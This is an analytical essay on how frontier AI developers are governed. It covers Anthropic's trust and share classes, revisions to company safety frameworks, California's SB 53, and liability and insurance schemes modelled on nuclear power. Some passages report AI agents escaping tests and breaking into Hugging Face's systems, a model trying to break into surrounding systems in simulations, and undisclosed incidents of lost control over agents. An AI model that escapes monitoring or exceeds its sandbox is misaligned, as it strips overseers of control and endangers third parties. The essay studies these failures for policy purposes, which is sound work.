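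The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust get their power from a special class of stock, Class T, which now consists of one share. It has no claim on profits, and its only important right is to elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, and the trust may choose four of them.

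The trust's majority has been fragile in practice. Its appointees first outnumbered the other directors in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board. In May another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post of 7 October, that the trust had still not replaced him five months later. Its appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust lacked a majority because it had left a seat empty, not because an investor had taken the majority away.

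Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares, presumably to give them time to act through their directors.

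Anthropic's board and trust do have one direct veto. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a model's risks. But if the company wants to go ahead mainly because rivals are creating similar dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

A veto is well placed there, because both firms in the two-firm race rush on the reasoning that "they will do it anyway". The example also gives the trustees a reason to be sceptical of that argument. If the rival is already rushing, a firm that stays careful gets 10 instead of 30, but it cuts the risk of an accident from 20% to 10% and so reduces society's expected loss by 1,000. Trustees who believed that a careless rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe would reach a different answer.

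A judgment like that depends heavily on the trustees' expertise. By October 2026, only one of the original five remained, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists his colleagues as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. The first trustees had included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Still, Bernanke has managed a financial crisis and Stubbs advises the government on national security, so both know something about deciding under pressure with poor information, though they would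 have to rely on others to tell them what a model can do.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's original design allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent, in case the experiment went badly. For years, outsiders did not know how large that supermajority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from May 2024, raised the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement would immediately see that the trustees had no real power. Anthropic published the agreement only in October 2026, as part of its stock market filing. This made the trust easier to examine, but the listing may also put more financial pressure on it.

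The filing also introduced a rival to the trust's power, a single Class F share held by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares the company issues, and it decides the elections for the board seats that the trust does not fill. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days, whereas the trust's share never expires. Employees received a separate class of shares that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

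Outside investors therefore pose the least threat to the trust. Anthropic's stock began trading in November 2026, but the company warns investors that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. The trust is much weaker against a chief executive backed by the other founders and the staff, roughly the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board.

Shareholders who think Anthropic is ignoring the trust's terms will find it hard to go to court. Sharma reports that to sue, an investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant votes, held continuously for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. If the shares carrying those votes were worth $500 billion, they would have to hold $50 billion of them for that whole time. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, so in most disputes the people with the right to sue will be insiders.

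Sharma also asks whether a company can afford to obey its own board, and suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before any launch. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A delay that cost a quarter of that revenue would come to $4.2 billion, or about 3% of its cash, which looks affordable. But Anthropic, expecting rapid growth, had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Executives who have signed such contracts will find a second or third delay much harder to accept than the first.

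### When one person is in charge

Other frontier developers have no comparable trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares, and Musk controls xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure that would make the lab more independent, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

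Investors have come to accept this. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Control by a founder can help safety, because a founder who wants to wait can ignore shareholders who do not. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while investors complained, and he could have spent that money on a pause instead. In the two-firm race, such a founder could accept the loss of 22 that comes from staying careful. But the same power lets a founder who is wrong about a danger go ahead, and no director can realistically dismiss them. If the AI developer belongs to a larger company, the people who understand the model best may also have to persuade executives who are thinking about search, advertising and cloud computing as well. Founder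 control makes the result depend on one person's judgment. That is a poor safeguard against a harm that could fall on everyone, because one careless founder could cause it even if most are careful.

| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee | Anthropic's trust | A controlling founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it see? | Poorly, by Toner's account | Its chair can attend the company's board meetings | Advance notice of some actions, and what its directors pass on | Yes, if staff speak up |
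| Can it decide? | Yes, including dismissing the chief executive | Yes, including halting a release | Mostly through directors, with a veto in one kind of case | Yes |
| Can it be overridden? | Not in law, but staff and investors did it | Not by investors' votes, but the same pressure could return | By founders and employees together | Hardly |
| Can it be replaced? | Directors chose their successors, in this case under duress | The foundation's directors choose their successors | Trustees choose their successors every year | Only if the founder gives up control |
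| Has it refused something costly? | It dismissed a chief executive and had to take him back | No public case | No public case | Depends on the founder |

OpenAI's present structure has the clearest power to stop a release, and Anthropic's overseers have the least to gain from a release. The last row of the table is still nearly empty, so it would be a mistake to rank the two much more finely. Anthropic as a company has made at least one expensive refusal. Early in 2026 it refused to lift its limits on military use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. But its chief executive announced that decision, and there is no sign that the trust had to force it on him.

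### A board that never says no

Even the best boards could have no record of blocking a launch, because executives who know that a board would refuse a dangerous one may never propose it.

Suppose an executive gains 22 if the board approves a risky release and loses 10, in delay and embarrassment, if it refuses. Proposing the release is worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about 69%, so the executive will never bring it to a board that would refuse nine times out of ten. That board will have no refusals on record, and neither will a board that approves everything, even though the first board's company has launched nothing dangerous and the second's may have launched a great deal.

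This kind of deterrence does happen. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a nuclear operator, yet few people would say that utilities ignored it. But utilities had seen the managers of Peach Bottom lose their jobs after defying it. Deterrence depends on executives believing that the board would win, and in the one public test at a frontier developer, OpenAI's board lost within a week. OpenAI's new committee has better legal support than that board had, including two attorneys general who might object. It is harder to judge whether the company's executives believe the committee would win. Anthropic's trust has never faced such a test.

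When a board rarely objects to releases, outsiders could tell whether it is strong or weak if they knew how many releases managers had withdrawn, delayed or changed before a vote because they expected an objection. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) already ends with a commentary by the trust, and the company plans to publish a report every year. The trust could include those numbers in its commentary without revealing anything about how a model works.

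## Do a company's written safety promises survive pressure from rivals?

A board that wants to stop a release needs a standard to judge the model against. Most frontier developers have written their own in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the usual form, described in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards are missing.

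A framework is therefore a conditional promise. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company promises to have certain protections ready or stop work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. Halting is the expensive part of the promise, and all three leading American developers have qualified their commitment to it.

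### What a promise can do in a race

Writing the promise early, before anyone has a finished model or a launch date to defend, helps. But its effect on rivals depends on the conditions attached to it.

If one firm in the two-firm race promises to be careful whatever its rival does, the rival rushes and gets 70, while the firm that made the promise gets 10. If each firm instead promises to be careful as long as the other is, and neither can break its word, each gets 48 if both are careful and 30 if both rush, so both choose care. This works only if the promises are binding. A firm that can rewrite its promise at will can still gain 22 by rushing first, and a rival that knows this has little reason to rely on the promise.

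The early frameworks were closer to the first kind of promise. They depended on what the company's own model could do, and mostly not on what other companies were doing.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. These five changes show the range:

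| | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Repeat the full tests after three months of accumulated improvements to a model | Repeat them after six months | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next danger level by the time models reach the present one | Reconsider every threshold whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels |
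| May 2025 | The security standard for dangerous models need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by ordinary users is likelier |
| February 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Promise to pause only in certain situations that depend on rivals | A careful company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe |
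| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk report | At least 200 employees see it, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions | Some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

The May 2025 change looks small, but Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether the company was letting its standards slip or revising them because of what it had learned.

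The February 2026 change went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, which means it dropped the promise before a rival had forced it to.

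In the two-firm race, one firm's caution still halves the risk. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if a careful company does enough good by staying at the front to outweigh the danger its own models add, which the example leaves out. That may be true, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most of them probably do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic makes no promise about a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations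 the policy does not cover.

The second promise resembles the matching promise that would keep both firms careful in the repeated game. But those firms stayed careful until they saw a rival rush, whereas Anthropic has to be careful only once it has strong evidence that its rivals are being careful. If it can't tell, the promise doesn't require it to be careful. Strong evidence about every rival is hard to get. If there were five competitors and each had a 90% chance of being able to prove it was being careful, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

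Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The second test requires progress at double its earlier pace. Anthropic's example is a year in which models improve as much as they would from an 81-fold increase in resources, when the normal yearly improvement had been equivalent to a nine-fold increase. In July 2026 it clarified that the overall pace has to rise. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI's help, and AI brings it back to the old pace, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that this has been difficult to define. Moving the threshold also changes when the promises to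 delay begin to apply.

### Google and OpenAI had already added conditions

Google DeepMind made its framework depend on what rivals do a year before Anthropic's rewrite. Its first version, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or release if a model reached warning thresholds before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Its reasoning, much like Anthropic's, was that the safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers had them. A further version in September 2025 broadened the framework by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers that Google tracks.

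Under OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The April 2025 version removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work, and kept two others. A model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, partly because it did not fit this definition.

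Experts disagreed about the revision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's first reading, calls the new version clearly better organised. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never said how sure it had to be that a safeguard works.

The 2025 version also included a clause on rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

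- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The first condition is strict if OpenAI applies it honestly. It would forbid OpenAI from rushing just because a rival had, since that adds to the overall risk. The exception would cover only cases where the rival has already done the damage, for example by letting anyone download a model that gives attackers the same help. But OpenAI decides whether the condition is met. The third condition sets a low minimum, because a company can be more protective than its most careless rival and still be careless. However, having to announce a reduction gives rivals, staff and regulators a chance to object. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

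### Astra reaches the top level

OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards that its 2025 framework would require at the Critical level, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, which was one of its reasons for slowing down that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level and declared its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds, and by early December it had apparently not published the revised framework it had promised in August.

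OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after requiring much stricter isolation and monitoring. Smaller-scale work on Astra had continued under the new controls while that run was stopped. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking misuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one attempt in twelve, so OpenAI added further layers of protection. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

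This is the best available test of a promise to halt development, and OpenAI partly kept it. The company gave up valuable training time, published its reasons, and added monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But development never stopped completely. OpenAI also wrote the missing standard while a finished product was waiting for it, then judged for itself that the product met the standard, which loses much of the advantage of writing a promise early.

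It is also hard to credit the framework alone for the delay, because the agents' break-in at Hugging Face had just embarrassed the company. The break-in showed another weakness of conditional promises, since a company has to notice that the condition applies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

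### Counting kept promises

Researchers have tried to measure more systematically whether companies kept an older set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met.

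The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from a broken promise. Most commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its secrets. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores can also be too generous. They don't show whether a company would have acted the same way without its promise, and a published description is weak evidence that a safeguard works. OpenAI had the best score, but its agents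 broke out of a test 19 months after the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the White House obtained public promises without arranging for anyone to check them. The evidence supports this modest conclusion well. They recommend more precise wording, different commitments for different kinds of company, and a public progress report, for instance after six months.

### When the law makes a company follow its own rules

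Some governments have since turned part of this into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. They must regularly report to the state on the risks of using models internally.

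| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks, which signatories of the EU's code do through a framework |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
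| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The size of the fine matters because breaking a promise can be very profitable. If the prize in the two-firm race were worth $10 billion, a firm would gain $2.2 billion by rushing while its rival stayed careful. California would have to prove 2,200 violations, each fined at the maximum, to cancel that gain. The EU could impose a $2.25 billion fine for a single serious failure by a company with $75 billion in turnover.

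SB 53 requires companies to keep their safety promises but doesn't set the content of those promises. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. Companies can also choose which promises to put under the law. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the California and EU rules. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but said this included internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Companies have an incentive to put their more ambitious promises in the voluntary document rather than the legal one.

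The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute was partly about the framework's wording. The framework called for protections against misaligned behaviour when staff made large-scale use of a model with High cyber capability, but it described the danger as arising when that capability was combined with an ability to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI held that the protections were needed only when a model had both capabilities. A company that writes its own legal duties can leave room for such disputes, intentionally or not.

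California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. When its attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, he did so under older law on unfair competition and public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also calls the company's safety promises deceptive in its complaint (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem.

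The court has not ruled on any of this, but if the state wins on deception, even a voluntary safety promise could carry legal risk. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total might be large if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Such a ruling could lead companies either to keep their safety promises or to make fewer of them.

### Was the promise ever binding?

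One reading of a loosened promise is that it never bound the company, which made the promise when keeping it required no sacrifice and rewrote it once it did. Anthropic's procedure fits this reading. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. A new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

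The other reading is that Anthropic replaced an impossible promise with one it can keep. A company that secretly expects to break a promise misleads everyone who relies on that promise, so it is better to admit the limits early than to wait for a crisis. In 2026, Anthropic also added duties that outsiders can check. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and must obtain an outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model.

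Both readings are partly right, but about different promises. Anthropic has strengthened its promise to report, but both it and Google have weakened their promises to stop in the situation where competition makes stopping hardest. Reports on a danger help regulators and rivals, but they don't reduce the danger unless somebody acts on them.

A company could keep the freedom to revise its promises and still make them more reliable by announcing changes in advance. SB 53 lets a developer explain a weaker rule up to 30 days after adopting it. A notice requirement could instead prevent a weaker rule from taking effect until six months after the company announced it. In the two-firm race, a firm gains by rushing because its rival is still being careful. If it had to announce its plan a round ahead, the rival could rush in the same round, and both would get 30 instead of their previous 48, so the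 firm would gain nothing by going first. But the notice period would have to be set by law, since a company could otherwise revise that too.

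## Can liability, insurance and pay make caution profitable?

Liability law might make even a company with unreliable promises behave carefully, because a company can change its own promises but not a court's order to pay for an accident. For this to work, the payment has to be more than the company gains by rushing.

In the two-firm race, each firm loses 100 in an accident. Call that loss *D* instead. Against a careful rival, a careful firm gets 50 − 0.02*D* and a firm that rushes gets 80 − 0.10*D*. Care pays better if

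50 − 0.02*D* > 80 − 0.10*D*, which means *D* > 375.

If its rival rushes, a careful firm gets 20 − 0.10*D* and a firm that also rushes gets 50 − 0.20*D*, so a firm does better by being careful when *D* is above 300. When *D* is above 375, it does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

The loss can also be large enough to drive even careful firms out of the race. If two careful firms had to split society's whole loss of 10,000, each would expect to win 50 but pay 100. The firms stay in the race, and stay careful, when *D* is between 375 and 2,500. Whether the public would be better off without the race depends on how much it gains from the product, which the example leaves out.

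### A firm that cannot pay

A firm worth 100 can lose at most 100, even if it owes damages of 375. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay all the damages it might owe, so liability doesn't fully deter it. Raising the award from 375 to 10,000 would not stop the firm from rushing, because it would lose 100 either way.

The usual remedy is to require the firm to buy insurance in advance. Suppose an accident costs each firm 400, insurance covers all of it, and the rival is careful. A fair premium is then 8 for a careful firm (2% of 400) and 40 for one that rushes (10% of 400).

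| | Payoff from care | Payoff from rushing |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer can tell which firms rush, and charges them 40 | 42 | 40 |
| The insurer cannot tell, and charges everyone 8 | 42 | 72 |

In the second case a firm gains 30 by rushing, up from 22 in the original example, because an accident no longer costs it anything. Compulsory insurance makes firms careful only if the insurer can see how they behave and charge careless firms more.

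### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

American nuclear power has had compulsory insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Congress wanted to guarantee victims some compensation and to limit what utilities and their suppliers could lose, so that they would be willing to build reactors. At first an operator bought $60 million of private insurance and the government guaranteed another $500 million. In 1975 Congress changed the law to gradually replace the government's share with a charge that all operators would pay after a large accident (Faure and Vanden Borre 2008, *Compensating Nuclear Damage*).

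The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the present sums:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Charge after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
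| Anything above the cap of $16.3 billion | Congress decides | The law names no source of money |

After a severe release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless. Reactor owners can be charged at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the whole charge could take more than six years. Nobody has had to pay it yet. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, well within the first layer.

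### Does the shared charge encourage care?

If the owner of a single reactor lets its yearly chance of a major accident rise by one in a thousand, the owner's expected charge goes up by $158,000 a year, and the expected charges on the other 94 reactors go up by about $14.9 million in total. Because the other owners bear about 99% of the extra cost, they have a strong reason to monitor the reactor's safety, while its owner has only a weak reason to be careful.

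This fits the way American operators inspect one another, but the dates suggest that the charge did not prompt the inspections. The charge was only $5 million per reactor when the utilities founded INPO in 1979, and it was still that in 1987. Today's larger charge may give them a further reason to keep inspecting.

*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) models how a larger charge would affect an individual owner. After Three Mile Island, the regulator required new safety systems, such as better control-room displays, but set no general deadline. Owners had a reason to wait, because the systems would get cheaper as others installed them. In the model, the average owner waited 3.81 years with a charge of $5 million and 3.58 years with a charge of $65 million. If owners who installed the system also got 30% off the charge, the wait fell to 1.65 years. The model assumes that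 owners calculate rationally and cannot pass the charge on to their customers, so the exact figures mean little. But the results are a good reason to vary the charge with each reactor's risk, and Congress still sets the same maximum for all reactors.

Premiums for the private layer do vary with risk, but the sums are small. In 1987 a good safety record could lower the premium by up to 20%, and a bad one could raise it by up to 30%. If the same range applied to the 2025 average premium of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, the worst operator would pay about $550,000 a year more than the best. That is less than the hypothetical reactor discussed earlier would lose in one day of outage.

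### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that its liability cap lets operators avoid the full cost of the worst accidents. Damage to the public from the Fukushima accident has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Estimates of what the cap is worth to the industry differ widely. Dubin and Rothwell put the cumulative subsidy at $111 billion by 1988, in 1985 dollars, according to Faure and Vanden Borre. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. Both figures depend on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can measure well. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that a coherent defence of the cap must show that it offsets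 another market distortion. One possible distortion is that coal plants do not pay for all the harm their smoke does.

A subsidy would not necessarily make reactor owners careless, because they could still lose the reactor in an accident. Dubin and Rothwell give an estimate of $1 billion for the clean-up at Three Mile Island, about 14 times what insurers paid for public claims and legal costs. The liability cap does not protect an owner from that loss. An AI developer has less of this incentive to be careful, because helping someone attack a power grid does not damage the model.

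The scheme also exempts reactors below 100 megawatts, which include many that start-ups plan to build, from the shared charge. They need at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government pays any further damages up to $560 million. A start-up that stays out of INPO may therefore have no financial stake in other operators' accidents either.

### A Price-Anderson Act for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar regime for frontier developers. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, a definition that includes near misses, unlike most of California's reporting rule. Liability would have three features:

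- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- It would be exclusive, so the developer alone would pay, and not its suppliers or customers.
- It would be limited by a cap, set well above what developers could pay on their own.

Developers would also have to carry insurance. Trout's main reason, apart from the judgment-proof problem, is that the companies most likely to win the race are those that most underestimate its risks. Such a company can ignore an uncertain lawsuit ten years away, but it can't ignore a premium due this year.

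Exclusive liability is the most doubtful feature. Faure and Vanden Borre criticise its use in the international nuclear treaties because a supplier that cannot be sued has less reason to be careful. Price-Anderson partly avoids this by letting victims sue anyone while the operator's insurance pays. Trout argues that the developer is usually best placed to prevent harm, especially as models act more independently. That is plausible when an agent escapes from its developer's test, but less so when a customer ignores warnings and connects the agent to a hospital's systems.

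Trout also thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care. In the two-firm race, raising *D* from 400 to 2,000 does not change either firm's choice, which partly supports this. But real companies have more than two choices. In the earlier version where the firms merged, the company refused to pay 10 to cut its risk from 2% to 1%. It would pay only if an accident cost it more than 1,000, so under a cap of 800 it would still take the basic precautions but not that one.

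### Would insurers be good inspectors?

Insurers often give advice or set safety rules, but competition limits what they can do. If an insurer pays for research, its rivals can use the results, and if it is too strict, its customers leave. Trout expects AI to be different because insurers would have to pool their money to cover the large losses AI could cause, and the law would require developers to buy insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells this liability cover to American reactors, works this way. It sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners.

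AI may be harder to insure because the losses are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance every year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 140, so a premium of $14,000 is enough. If all 10,000 use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in about one year in 100, which few insurers could survive.

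Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to set a price. If one underwriter thinks the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss is one in 10,000 and another thinks it is one in 100, the fair premium is $1 million by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Nuclear insurers had a milder version of this problem. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that premiums in the 1980s implied an accident risk at least 30 times the regulator's estimate, so either the insurance was extremely expensive to run or the insurers were far more worried than the regulator.

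The nuclear pool was able to insure reactors partly because Congress limited its exposure and the reactors changed slowly enough for engineers to understand them. An AI insurer would need access to a developer's monitoring and unreleased models, which METR and the other embedded evaluators have only begun to get. Unlike the evaluators, an insurer could make this access a condition of cover. Even then, the law would have to define an insurable AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes about the definition. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI.

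### What insurers covered in 2026

In practice, insurers became less willing to cover AI during 2026. From January, American insurers could add standard wording to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Interest in such exclusions was growing by July (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

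In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Her company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the trade press describes the same trend. Some insurers do sell narrower cover. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, for example, have offered policies since 2025 for losses from malfunctioning AI tools.

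Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI, but frontier developers need far more cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than the private insurance for a single reactor site.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned that its insurance might not cover all the harm an AI incident could cause, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Losses might exceed what insurers could pay or knew how to assess (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance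 did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay that settlement. It could also have paid for the damage from Fukushima, at least before spending the money on computing power. Only a disaster that cost more than that would therefore leave the largest developers unable to pay damages. For such disasters, Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort, which protects victims but brings back the subsidy.

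Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market, which Allen wants in order to speed up the use of AI. Such a market could still make AI safer if businesses could get cover only for tools that had passed an inspection. But it would do little about a developer's unreleased models, which have no customers to insure.

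### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding care, whereas Trout would make carelessness more expensive. The government would authorise private bodies to check whether developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort lawsuits, in which victims seek compensation for harm, when the harm came from customers misusing their models.

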